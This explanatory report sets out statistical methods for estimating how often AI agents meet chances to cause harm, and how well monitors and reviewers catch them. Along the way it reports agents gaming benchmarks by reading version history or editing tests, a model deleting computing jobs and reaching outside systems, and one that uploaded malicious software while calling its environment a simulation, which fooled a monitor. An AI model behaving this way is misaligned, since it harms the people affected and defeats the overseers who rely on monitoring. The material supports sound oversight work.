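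Inclusion probabilities in the race are not exactly proportional to weight. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) gives an example in which two items are drawn from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. Under proportional inclusion, the heavy item would appear in 80% of samples and each of the others in 40%. The race gives 70% and 43%, because the heavy item can take only one of the two places. Pinterest therefore stores the largest key it kept, τ, and approximates each inclusion probability as 1 − exp(−wτ). When the sample is a tiny part of the traffic, this is close to the sample size times the post's share of the total weight. Dobi and colleagues omit the sample size from their shorthand for this, and using that shorthand would make the inverse-probability weights far too large.

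A reservoir sample can change until the stream ends, so a reviewer who starts on the 10th may read an episode that a later one replaces. If the company wants reviews to start at once, it can use a separate random number to decide whether to include each episode as it arrives. Those decisions would be final, but the sample size would vary by about 45 around 2,000.

#### Many breakdowns from one sample

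For every sampled post, Pinterest stores how many views came from each part of its site, each country and so on. It can then use the same sample and selection probabilities to estimate the prevalence in any of these segments. The company could break down its own rate by product, permission level or type of customer in the same way. For each segment, it would add up the weights of the finds and divide by the number of episodes in that segment, which it knows from its logs.

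Estimates for small segments will often depend mostly on one or two finds with large weights. Suppose a product has 50,000 episodes, and reviewers using the half-uniform design find nine opportunities in flagged episodes, two in raised-score episodes and one in a low-score episode. The estimate is about 1,430 episodes with opportunities, or 2.9%, and the low-score find accounts for 63% of that estimate. The company should publish the number of finds and the largest weight beside every breakdown. Pinterest has the same problem with heavily weighted posts, and it flags days when a few of them dominate the estimate.

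### Tuning the weights and reading the effective sample size

Dobi and colleagues set out four steps for choosing the parameters for a new policy:

1. Decide how small a weekly change the team has to detect, guess the prevalence, and work out the interval width and effective sample size that this requires.
2. Start with ν at 1, γ at 0 or 1, and ε below the lowest observed score.
3. Run both values of γ for a few days, recording the effective sample size, the number of violations found and the width of the interval.
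4. Raise γ only until the sample contains enough violations, and keep the effective sample size above the target.

The last step is needed because steep weights can widen the interval. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though violations made up 20% of the sample.

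A γ of 1 helped there, although sampling in strict proportion to a calibrated score would not have, because the simulated scores understate the differences in risk. Under the distributions Dobi and colleagues used, a post scored 0.8 has about a 72% chance of violating the policy, while a post scored 0.2 has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The right exponent therefore depends on the flagger, so the company can't just copy Pinterest's. Part of the failure at γ = 4 also comes from estimating the total number of views from the same sample, which lets harmless posts with huge weights distort the result. The company can avoid that problem by dividing by its known total of 1,000,000.

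The effective sample size in these steps is the statistician Leslie Kish's approximation, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of reviews when the weights are equal, and falls as they become more uneven. It can't exceed the number of reviews, because it leaves out the benefit of sampling more heavily where opportunities are common. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) instead compares each design with uniform sampling, as in the stratified example.

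The two measures can be far apart:

| Company's design, 2,000 reviews | Kish's approximation | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 220 | 1,080 |
| Half uniform | 1,200 | 4,450 |

If the company followed Pinterest's fourth step literally, it would reject the better of these designs, the half-uniform one, for some targets that the design meets. For an interval of plus or minus 0.35 points, the company would need an effective sample size of about 4,000 under the first step, but Kish's figure can't exceed the number of reviews, which is 2,000. The half-uniform design still meets that target, with an interval of plus or minus 0.33 points. Kish's figure is a useful warning of uneven weights, but the company should choose its design by the expected width of the interval.

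A team can compare sampling schemes using last month's reviewed sample. It can weight the sample to represent the whole month, then calculate what the variance would have been under other selection probabilities. This avoids running two schemes side by side, which would be expensive with 2,000 human reviews a month.

When Pinterest sampled by views and risk in production instead of by views alone, the share of violations in the sample rose 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas. Those figures don't show how much the intervals narrowed, because a sample can contain more violations and also more uneven weights, which widen the interval. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. By contrast, the company's monthly interval extends about a quarter of the estimate in each direction, so the company could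 detect only much larger changes. Pinterest can label this many items because it uses a language model, and it monitors the model's errors by comparing its labels with human ones.

### When the scores are wrong or change during the month

Inaccurate scores can make the estimate noisier, just as poor strata can. Li and colleagues tested this with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate's messaging, sampling people in proportion to how uncertain a predictive model was about their answers. When the model had little training data, this gave a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling. They saw similar trouble in text-labelling tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence, because an overconfident model gives some items it has labelled wrongly a very small chance of being selected.

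Their solution is to estimate how large the model's errors are and use that estimate to decide how much uniform sampling to mix in. In large samples, this does no worse than either uniform or score-based sampling. On the survey data, they got the best results with a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the probabilities instead of averaging them. But a geometric mixture has no fixed cap on the weights, so the plain average is safer for a company with little evidence about its flagger's errors.

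Dobi and colleagues simulated a score going stale by weakening its ability to separate violations from harmless posts. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Kish's figure barely changed, so a team watching only that number would have missed the problem, which was clearer from the number of violations found.

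The company can also change flaggers halfway through the month if it keeps the probability it used to draw each episode. The estimate becomes biased if someone later recalculates the weights with the new scores. An episode drawn at 45 times the average probability stands for 11 episodes, but if the new flagger gives it a low score, the recalculated weight could be 5,000. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) advises storing the probability of each audit with the data. It also recommends a minimum audit rate within every segment, because the overall rate can look adequate even when nobody checks one of the segments.

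The sampling rule can change in response to what reviewers find. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) use a random pilot to set the selection probabilities for a second wave of human audits. The results stay unbiased even if the model used to set those probabilities is wrong, provided that the probabilities are known, have a minimum above zero and don't depend on the answers the audits are meant to reveal. These conditions fail if a reviewer skips an episode because it looks dull.

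### Strata or individual probabilities

When all the episodes in a group have the same score, giving each episode its own selection probability is no more precise than drawing a fixed number from each group. If the company drew exactly 460 flagged, 550 raised-score and 990 low-score episodes, the standard error would be 1,671 episodes. If it drew episodes individually with the same expected numbers, the standard error would be 1,683, because the number from each group would vary by chance. Many flaggers give scores that bunch at a few values, so their results will be close to this.

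Giving each episode its own sampling probability is more useful when scores are finely graded and informative within each group, when episodes differ in size as well as risk, or when the company wants to combine several signals without creating dozens of tiny strata. The gain may still be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the variance under uniform auditing was only 7.7% higher than under the ideal allocation. A design based on a pilot cut that excess to 1.8% with 500,000 episodes, but with 20,000 it did hardly better than uniform auditing.

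For 2,000 human reviews a month, stratified sampling is a better starting point than drawing in proportion to the score. The weights take only a few values, anyone can check them, and exact confidence intervals are available for the small counts in the low-score group. The company can later draw by score within a large stratum, giving every episode there the same minimum chance of selection, if reviewers find that higher-scoring episodes in that stratum more often give the agent a chance to do harm.

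### Searches that cannot give a rate

Some methods do not use selection probabilities and aim only to find problems quickly. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that looks for unusual behaviour without a description of what counts as bad. A language model summarises each agent action in general terms, such as "run the test suite". The tool then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of transcripts has more actions than the others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. The tool can also rank actions for review, favouring those that are distinctive of one group and unlike those already ranked.

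The researchers tried the method on three sets of coding transcripts. In Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite deleted code, they discovered agents could recover the original from the project's version history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In ImpossibleBench, where the tasks can't be solved honestly, they looked for agents that edited the tests. In transcripts of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, they looked for another version-history exploit.

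To measure the saving in effort, they used strict text rules to mark the clear cases of misbehaviour, then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching one. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, Hodoscope | 1st action | 4th | 3rd |
| First case, uniform sampling | 6th | 91st | 29th |
| True share of actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
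| Share in first 20, Hodoscope | 28% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Share in first 20, uniform sampling | 16.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

Hodoscope finds a first case of misbehaviour much faster than uniform sampling. But treating the first 20 actions it selects as a sample would overstate the share of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.6 on Commit0, 2 on SWE-bench and more than 5 on ImpossibleBench. Uniform sampling comes close to the true share on all three benchmarks.

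Weighting cannot correct an estimate made from the ranked list, because the tool always takes the highest-ranked action next. The top actions are certain to be chosen and the rest have no chance, so weights that divide by the probability of selection would require dividing by zero. The size of the error also differs between the three sets, so a correction learned on one would fail on another. The company could instead draw actions at random, using the tool's measure of distinctiveness as the score and giving every action the same minimum chance of selection. The estimators would then work again.

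Hodoscope also has limits as a tool for finding opportunities. It compares what agents did, so it is likely to miss opportunities they passed up. It needs at least two groups to compare, and Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

Searching is more useful for improving the rubric. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent searched the version history for the answer, and the model called it a routine step. It recognised the problem once they described the exploit. If a search finds an unfamiliar way for agents to reach production data, the company can add it to the rubric before scoring the next month. The company can also count every case the search found this month as a take-all stratum and draw its random sample from the remaining traffic.

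## Measuring the flagger's precision and recall

The company can use the same sample, drawn with known inclusion probabilities, to estimate both the opportunity rate and the flagger's precision and recall. Of the 10,000 flagged episodes, reviewers read 600 and found an opportunity in 360, which puts precision at 60%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 64%. At that precision, about 6,000 of the flagged episodes contain an opportunity. Recall also depends on how many opportunities the flagger missed, which the company estimated at 4,500 in the raised-score stratum and 2,250 in the low-score one. The flagger therefore caught about 6,000 of 12,750 opportunities, or 47%.

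The recall is much less certain than the precision, because the estimate of 2,250 episodes in the low-score stratum rests on two cases in 800 reviews. An exact interval, which uses the probability of each possible count instead of a standard error, puts the rate in that stratum between 0.03% and 0.9%, or about 270 to 8,100 episodes. If the figures for the other two strata are right, recall is 56% with 270 episodes and 32% with 8,100.

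### What each measure costs

Estimating precision takes relatively few reviews because every flagged episode that a reviewer reads counts towards it. With about 370 reviews, the company could estimate its flagger's precision to within 5 percentage points. To estimate recall equally well, its reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged episodes, even if the company split them between the two strata in the best way. Recall takes more reading because fewer than one unflagged episode in a hundred contains an opportunity.

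Reading false flags also helps to improve the rubric. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest checked the labelling model's false positives, they typically found posts close to what the policy forbids and rarely found harmless ones. The company's false flags may likewise be mostly near misses, such as passwords to test databases.

In the company's month, the 6,750 missed opportunities outnumber the 4,000 false flags, so the share flagged is 22% below the estimated opportunity rate. When opportunities are rarer, false flags outnumber missed opportunities. If the prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1% and recall is 90%, Dobi and colleagues' formula gives a flagged share 90% above the prevalence.

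### Reading a random sample of unflagged episodes

The most direct way to estimate recall is to draw unflagged episodes at random and count the opportunities in them. Lawyers use the same method when software has sorted a large collection of documents for a lawsuit, and they call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recounts how the field came to favor samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

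The margin is two points in the worst case, when half the pile is relevant. At the company's rate among unflagged episodes, 0.68%, a sample of 2,399 would have a margin of about 0.33 points. Across 990,000 episodes, that is about 3,300 missed opportunities either way on an estimate of 6,750, so recall could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The elusion rate can be small even when the flagger has missed more than half the cases.

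A sample that turns up no cases gives only an upper limit on the rate. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a team whose human graders catch 80% of flaws must read about 75 transcripts, and find nothing, to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence. With a scanner that catches half of flaws, the number rises to about 120. Ruling out a rate above 0.25% would take about 1,500 human reviews, again assuming graders catch 80% of flaws. In the company's low-score stratum, a rate of 0.25% would still mean 2,250 episodes.

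Some published assurances rest on reading of this kind but give too little detail to calculate recall. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check automated scoring in key settings, such as its monitoring of reinforcement learning. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scores, and did not see many important misses. Suppose that 40 hours of such reading covered 80 random unflagged episodes from the company's month. The readers would have a 58% chance of finding no opportunities, even though the flagger misses 53% of them.

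### Stratifying the unflagged episodes and reweighting

The company divided its unflagged episodes into two strata, which gave a more precise estimate than a plain random sample would have. It reviewed 1,400 of these episodes and found 32 opportunities for harm. Its estimate of the number the flagger missed has a standard error of about 1,780 episodes. If it had drawn the same number of episodes without strata, it would have found nine or ten opportunities, and the standard error would have been about 2,180.

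The gain can be larger when scores separate the cases better. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the method by simulating a classifier that finds the few paragraphs about wages in notes from a central bank's talks with firms. The simulation drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, weighted the results, and repeated this 1,000 times. Stratified and random samples both gave recall estimates close to the true value of 0.950 on average, but the stratified estimates varied less, with a reported variability of 0.014 compared with 0.034 for random samples.

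The weights are essential for recall. Of the 392 opportunities the company's reviewers found, 360 were in flagged episodes, so the unweighted recall is 92%, almost double the weighted figure. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a production system for screening content quality, uses the same weights to estimate how much the system misses. The miss rate is the weighted number of problems among the items the system passed automatically, divided by the weighted number of problems among all items.

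PinSieve also clips extreme weights, which can make recall look too high. If the company capped every weight at 500, its two low-score finds would count as 1,000 episodes instead of 2,250, and recall would appear to be 52%.

Even with stratified sampling, the recall estimate depends heavily on a few opportunities. Finding one more among the 800 low-score reviews would have lowered it to 43%, and finding one fewer would have raised it to 52%. The method also depends on reviewers recognising opportunities, since any they miss in unflagged episodes make the recall estimate too high.

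### The July 2026 audit of agentic benchmarks

Mohl and colleagues used this design to test four scanners that look for flaws in agent benchmarks. Each scanner looked for one kind of flaw: ways the agent could see the answer, broken tools, unclear instructions about the answer's format, or tasks an agent could pass by guessing. Each ran on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether the agent passes). A grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

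The researchers sought 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, hoping to collect about 100 verified positives. By their calculation, that would be enough to estimate a true recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. No scanner had close to 100 verified positives. The table gives the weighted recall with its 95% interval. It includes two ways of combining the models: averaging their grades and rounding down, or flagging any transcript that either model flags.

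| Flaw | Verified positives | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Average, rounded down | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 62 | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) | 0.42 (0.33–0.53) | 0.39 (0.30–0.51) | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) | 0.15 (0.08–0.30) | 0.61 (0.40–0.89) |
| Guessable task | 19 | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.44 (0.29–0.64) | 0.52 (0.36–0.73) | 0.93 (0.79–1.00) |
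| Broken tool | 10 | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) | 0.17 (0.00–0.46) | 0.10 (0.00–0.32) | 0.78 (0.45–1.00) |

Recall ranges from 0.10 to 0.93, and several intervals are too wide to tell whether a scanner catches most flaws or few. The GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools missed only one of the ten verified cases, but its weighted recall was 0.74 because the missed case came from the thinly sampled unflagged group and so counted for more.

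The answer-format scanner shows the effect of the weights most clearly. On GPT-5.4 it flagged 14 of the 20 verified cases (70%), but its weighted recall is 0.25, so the average missed case must have had about seven times the weight of the average caught one.

Finding 100 positives would not be enough for the company either, if most came from flagged episodes. Its reviewers have already found 392, but only 32 of those are episodes the flagger missed. The company can judge the likely error in its recall estimate better from the number of misses, and how unevenly they are weighted, than from the total number of positives.

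The human graders in the test could see the scanners' output. Graders who knew that a scanner had passed a transcript may have read it less suspiciously and missed flaws, which would make the measured recall too high. The GPT-5.4 scanner for visible answers had a recall of 0.70 in the test, up from 0.53 in the earlier development set, where graders worked without scanners. This rise is consistent with such influence, but the two sets contained different tasks, and the recall of the same scanner on Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.42.

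### Planting synthetic cases

A team can plant its own positives instead of searching for them. It can write transcripts that contain an opportunity for harm, or put a production password where a trial agent will come across it, then count how many of these cases the flagger catches. Creating a hundred cases this way takes far less work than the thousands of reviews needed to find a hundred natural misses.

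However, this figure measures recall only on the planted cases. People tend to make the opportunities they invent recognisable, and they can't plant kinds they haven't thought of. Suppose the flagger catches 80 of the company's 100 planted cases. If the company divided the 6,000 real opportunities among its flags by 0.8, it would estimate 7,500 opportunities for the month, but the estimate from the weighted sample is 12,750.

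Anthropic's April report shows how much recall can vary with the test set. The monitor that reads only an agent's output flagged 96% of a set of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden side task, but only 72% of synthetic reasoning passages that Anthropic produced by prompting a model to play a misaligned persona. A second monitor, which also reads the prompt, flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour. It flagged five of seven internal transcripts that staff picked out for recklessness or security risk, though seven are too few to establish a gap. On a harder benchmark, the second monitor caught 87% of cases when they were shown alone and 63% when they followed a long stretch of ordinary work, so short planted transcripts may overstate recall on long episodes.

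If flags pass through further filters before anyone sees them, the test has to cover those filters too. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a review by an AI governance research organisation, criticises the laboratories' reporting on this point, finding that Anthropic discloses how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person through the whole pipeline. The April report does include one small test of a second stage, which discards 95% of the flags it receives. Staff inserted five red-team transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four.

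Four out of five is consistent with a recall anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage of the output-only monitor. In two incidents in real traffic, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on to a reviewer, probably because it concentrates on paths to more serious harm.

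GovAI recommends that companies publish these figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little. But nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned agents to compare them with. Opportunities are easier to imitate because a company can copy the natural ones its reviewers find in unflagged episodes, but those copies cover only the kinds of miss that reviewers have already noticed.

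### Comparing flags with staff reports and known incidents

A company can check whether its flagger catches the problems that employees notice on their own while working with agents. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence of high recall if employees catch only the obvious cases. OpenAI has also said that it could not confidently measure false negatives on real traffic.

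The comparison would give the right recall if staff were equally likely to report the opportunities that the flagger catches and the ones it misses. But an episode that is obvious to a person is probably also easier for a model to detect. Suppose staff report 20 episodes in a month, the agent destroyed something in all of them, and the flagger had flagged 18. The comparison gives a recall of 90%, although recall over all opportunities is 47%, because it leaves out the episodes that nobody reports, such as one in which an agent read a production password and carried on with its work.

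A list of known incidents has the same weakness. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts led to the disclosure of three incidents. That scan had left out a group of transcripts that also had internet access, and staff found a fourth incident there. They then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude, which picked out all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

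Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search with a recall of only 40% would do so about once in 40 attempts. Staff also knew about the four incidents when they designed the wider search, so the check showed that the search could recover cases of a kind they already understood, but not how many unfamiliar cases remained. The first scan failed because of a gap in the sampling frame, not because the flagger missed a case.

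Reports and known cases are still useful as a minimum standard. If the flagger misses an incident that an employee noticed at once, something is badly wrong with its rubric or the data it receives. But the company should estimate recall from the stratified sample.

### When recall depends on what the agent did

A recall of 47% distorts the estimated conditional propensity only if the flagger misses some kinds of opportunity more often than others. It probably misses opportunities the agent declined more often than those it took, because a deletion leaves a command and its consequences in the transcript, while a declined opportunity may leave only a password in a configuration file. Flagged episodes would then contain a higher proportion of harmful actions than all opportunities do, and the estimate would be too high.

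Suppose agents took 60 of the month's 12,750 opportunities, and the flagger catches 90% of those but only 40% of the rest:

| | Opportunities | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Declined | 12,690 | 40% | 5,076 |
| All | 12,750 | 40% | 5,130 |

The true propensity is 60 out of 12,750, or 0.47%. Among flagged opportunities it is 54 out of 5,130, or 1.05%, more than twice as high. In general, the propensity among flagged opportunities equals the true propensity times the recall on taken opportunities, divided by the overall recall. The 40% overall recall in this example is lower than the company's estimate but well within its range.

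Measuring precision would not reveal the problem, because reviewers would correctly confirm all 5,130 as real opportunities. Reviewing more flagged episodes would only measure the 1.05% more exactly.

Published tests suggest that recall varies in this way. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners were more likely to flag transcripts that humans had graded as more severe, except that on Sonnet 4.6 the scanner for broken tools hardly distinguished flawed transcripts from sound ones. Their scanners were also more likely to flag a transcript if the agent had tried to cheat than if it had attempted the same kind of task in good faith. In Anthropic's April tests, the output-only monitor sometimes failed to flag reasoning in which a model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, even when the signal was clear enough that Anthropic wanted it flagged. These cases are opportunities the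 model declined, so they belong in the denominator of a propensity estimate.

The bias can also make the estimated propensity too low. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors on its cybersecurity incidents, the monitors missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description. If agents that do harm often describe their actions as harmless, the flagger may miss a larger share of the opportunities that agents take. With a recall of 20% on those and 40% on the rest, the company would calculate a propensity of 0.24%, about half the true one.

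The weighted sample avoids this bias in principle, because it includes unflagged episodes. But if agents took only 60 opportunities to do harm in a million episodes, the company's 2,000 reviews would include about three of them, too few to estimate a propensity. The company could instead search the whole month for harmful actions with a separate flagger, confirm each one, and divide the number confirmed by the estimated total of 12,750 opportunities, so that both counts cover all the traffic. If that search found 54 of the 60, the result would be 0.42%, close to the true 0.47%.

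### Choosing a threshold

The company could raise its recall by counting the raised-score episodes as flagged too:

| Score needed for a flag | Flagged | With an opportunity | Precision | Recall | Recall, given the interval for the low-score stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 47% | 32%–56% |
| Raised or high | 100,000 | 10,500 | 10.5% | 82% | 56%–97% |

The lower threshold catches 4,500 more opportunities but adds 85,500 false flags. A team that has to investigate every flag could not use it, but a team that wants the flagger to exclude as little as possible might prefer it. Moving the threshold does not change the estimate of 12,750, which comes from the three strata and their weights, or reduce the uncertainty about the low-score stratum.

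Combining models is another way to trade precision for recall. For unclear answer formats, the benchmark scanners' recall was 0.25 and 0.45 with each model alone, and 0.61 when a flag from either model counted. Precision fell slightly, from 0.37 and 0.31 to 0.30. For visible answers, adding the second model raised recall only from 0.70 to 0.75, because it caught few cases that GPT-5.4 had missed.

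A team should keep the threshold for a flag separate from the definition of a case. On their development transcripts for visible answers, Mohl and colleagues compared the usual cut-off, a grade of 2, with a cut-off of 1, which includes potential flaws. With GPT-5.4, recall rose from 0.53 to 0.59 and precision fell from 0.49 to 0.40. But the lower cut-off also applied to the human grades, so the number of cases to find rose from 32 to 63, and the two recall figures are for different sets of cases. If the company lowers its threshold, reviewers should keep applying the same tests for an opportunity.

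A threshold also looks better on the transcripts used to choose it than it would on new ones, because the choice partly fits chance features of those transcripts. PinSieve selects thresholds on one month's data and keeps them fixed for the next, unseen month. The company can do the same with its monthly samples.

### Measuring again after a change

Recall depends on the flagger, the agent and the traffic, so a change in any of them can make an old figure wrong. In the benchmark audit, the scanner for guessable tasks had a recall of 0.93 running on GPT-5.4 and 0.44 running on Sonnet 4.6, with identical instructions. A company that switched its flagger to a different model without changing the rubric could therefore lose half its recall. Smaller changes may matter too. Anthropic wrote in April that it regularly updated its second-stage filters without evaluating the effect on recall.

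New kinds of traffic can cause errors that no one saw in development. The audit's development set contained no conversations with a simulated customer. When one appeared in the test set, the GPT-5.4 scanner treated ordinary facts from the customer, such as which order contained a tablet, as leaked answers. The Sonnet 4.6 scanner read the same exchange correctly. Similarly, recall figures measured before Anthropic widened its internal monitoring in August 2026 may not hold for the added traffic.

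Overall recall can change even if the flagger's recall on each kind of task stays the same. Suppose it catches 80% of opportunities in coding and 20% in email. If each accounts for half of all opportunities, overall recall is 50%. If email grows to three-quarters of opportunities, overall recall drops to 35%. A new agent can also change recall if the flagger relies on the agent's remarks, such as a comment that a database is live. If the new agent comments less and recall falls from 47% to 30%, the company will see about 2,200 fewer correct flags and may think that opportunities have become rarer.

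Each monthly sample gives a new estimate of recall, but it can detect only large changes. With 600 reviews of flagged transcripts a month, precision would have to change by about 6 points between two months to stand out from chance, and recall by about 18 points. Pooling months gives a narrower range for recall, provided nothing important has changed between them. If reviewers found two low-score opportunities in each of three similar months, pooling would narrow the range from 32%–56% to 39%–53%.

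Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose a way to get more precise estimates from a small, regular budget of labels. Their method gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size, then favours items within it according to a score. They tested it on six datasets, estimating classifiers' overall error rates, not recall. On credit-default data with 500 labels, plain random sampling had a mean squared error 1.42 times that of the combined method, 1.11 times that of strata alone and 1.02 times that of scores alone. On a set of handwritten digits, scores alone did better than the combination, with ratios of 3.44 and 2.20. For the company, proportional allocation would leave only about 20 reviews for flagged episodes, so it would have to add more to estimate precision usefully.

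When only the flagger changes, the company can test the new version on the 2,000 episodes that people have already reviewed, keeping each episode's original weight. Suppose the new flagger catches 340 of the 360 opportunities in the old flagged stratum, 20 of the 30 in the raised-score stratum and one of the two in the low-score stratum. Its estimated recall is 77%, up from 47% for the old version. Without the weights, both versions would appear to catch 92%. The one opportunity it catches in the low-score stratum accounts for 9 points of the new figure, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. The company should also leave out any episodes it used as examples in the new rubric, because they would inflate the new flagger's results.

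Planted cases are useful here too, since the company can run the same set before and after every change with little effort. A drop from 80 caught to 60 would be a clear warning, even though neither number is the recall on real traffic. If the number caught stays at 80, the company still needs the next month's sample, because the planted set contains none of the new kinds of work the agents have taken on.

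## Human review and agreement among reviewers

The estimates so far treat the reviewers' labels as correct, but a single misjudged transcript in the low-score stratum changes the month's estimated total by 1,125 episodes. A fixed review procedure makes such mistakes rarer, and having two people read some of the same transcripts shows how often reviewers disagree.

### The codebook, training and blinding

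Reviewers work from a codebook, which contains the same definitions as the flagger's rubric and a set of worked cases. In the company's codebook, the billing agent that read the production password is a positive case, and an agent that read the password to a disposable test database is a negative one. A borderline case might be an agent that listed a folder containing a file called "prod_credentials" but never opened the file. Under the single-call rule this is not an opportunity, because the agent did not yet have the password. Reviewers will decide such cases differently if the codebook doesn't cover them.

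A good codebook can greatly improve agreement. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when users push them, six coders applied a codebook to 198 transcripts. Their agreement with the author's labels had a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement (kappa is explained below). When the same coders used rules that predated the codebook, kappa was 0.68 to 0.81.

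Training can be short. Two student assistants in that study spent about 45 minutes going through a worked example with the codebook's author. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which audits a chatbot that helps people reflect, two coders labelled the same 40 turns, compared their labels and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then measured their agreement on 200 new turns. New turns were needed because people who have just discussed 40 cases will agree on them even if the codebook is still unclear. The company can train its reviewers on last month's transcripts to keep practice labels out of this month's estimate.

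Reviewers should not see the flagger's score, the episode's stratum or one another's labels. Dubois and colleagues add that raters should ideally not know what result the researcher expects, and that researchers who validate their own scanners should read transcripts in random order. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a study of agents that operate phones, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed their two reviewers the user's instruction, the history, the screen and the agent's next action, but not which model had acted, how software had scored the action or what the other reviewer thought.

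### What reviewers need beyond the transcript

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a reviewer needs the full instructions an agent received to judge whether it cheated. They write that missing information like this is often the obstacle to log analysis in practice. An agent's instructions may come from several places, including the model's provider and the software around the model, so reconstructing what the agent saw can take some work.

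To judge an opportunity, the company's reviewers need the agent's permissions and the state of the code repository as they were when the episode ran. The repository shows, for instance, which database a configuration file pointed to and whether changes needed approval. If an administrator removed the agent's write access on the 20th, a reviewer who checks the current settings on the 30th will wrongly conclude that the agent could not have deleted anything on the 10th.

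Missing context also causes disagreements that look like differences of judgment. Without a list of live databases, one reviewer may assume that "billing-db-2" is live while another assumes it is a copy, and no change to the codebook will settle it. Reviewers can also disagree when they don't know what the user authorised. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a message it has drafted, which is acceptable if the user asked it to send the message but not if the user asked only for a draft. Their reviewers therefore worked from a written protocol stating what the agent could do without asking again.

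*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, November 2026) shows how much can depend on records outside the transcript. It examines what agents do when a block of code fails after some of its changes have taken effect. The researchers replayed 200 episodes from a simulated set of applications and saved the database before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 episodes, the database confirmed a partial change and the outcome was clear. Agents went on to do harm in 30 of these, for example by placing the same order twice. The weighted rate of harm was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

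The labels were based on digests of the episodes, and three cases remained undecided until the researchers looked up the task data. Another seven episodes were first labeled "harmless" because the saved databases showed no change, but the agents had written to tables that the saved copies did not cover. A second reader with the same incomplete copies would probably have made the same mistake.

### Second readings, adjudication and "unable to tell"

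The company could have a second person read 100 random episodes from each stratum without seeing the first reader's label. These 300 readings would take 150 hours at 30 minutes each, on top of the original 2,000 reviews.

The company should also get a second reading of every low-score episode that the first reader marks as an opportunity. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless episodes, 800 low-score reviews will produce about four false positives, twice the number of opportunities the company recorded there. Rechecking only the "yes" labels can lower the count but not raise it, so the random second readings have to include "no" labels too.

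When the two readers disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, decides. The company should keep the readers' original labels, because it can't measure agreement from labels that have already been reconciled. Tang and colleagues calculated agreement before their third expert resolved the differences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents act in risky situations, also stores each annotator's labels separately from the final ones.

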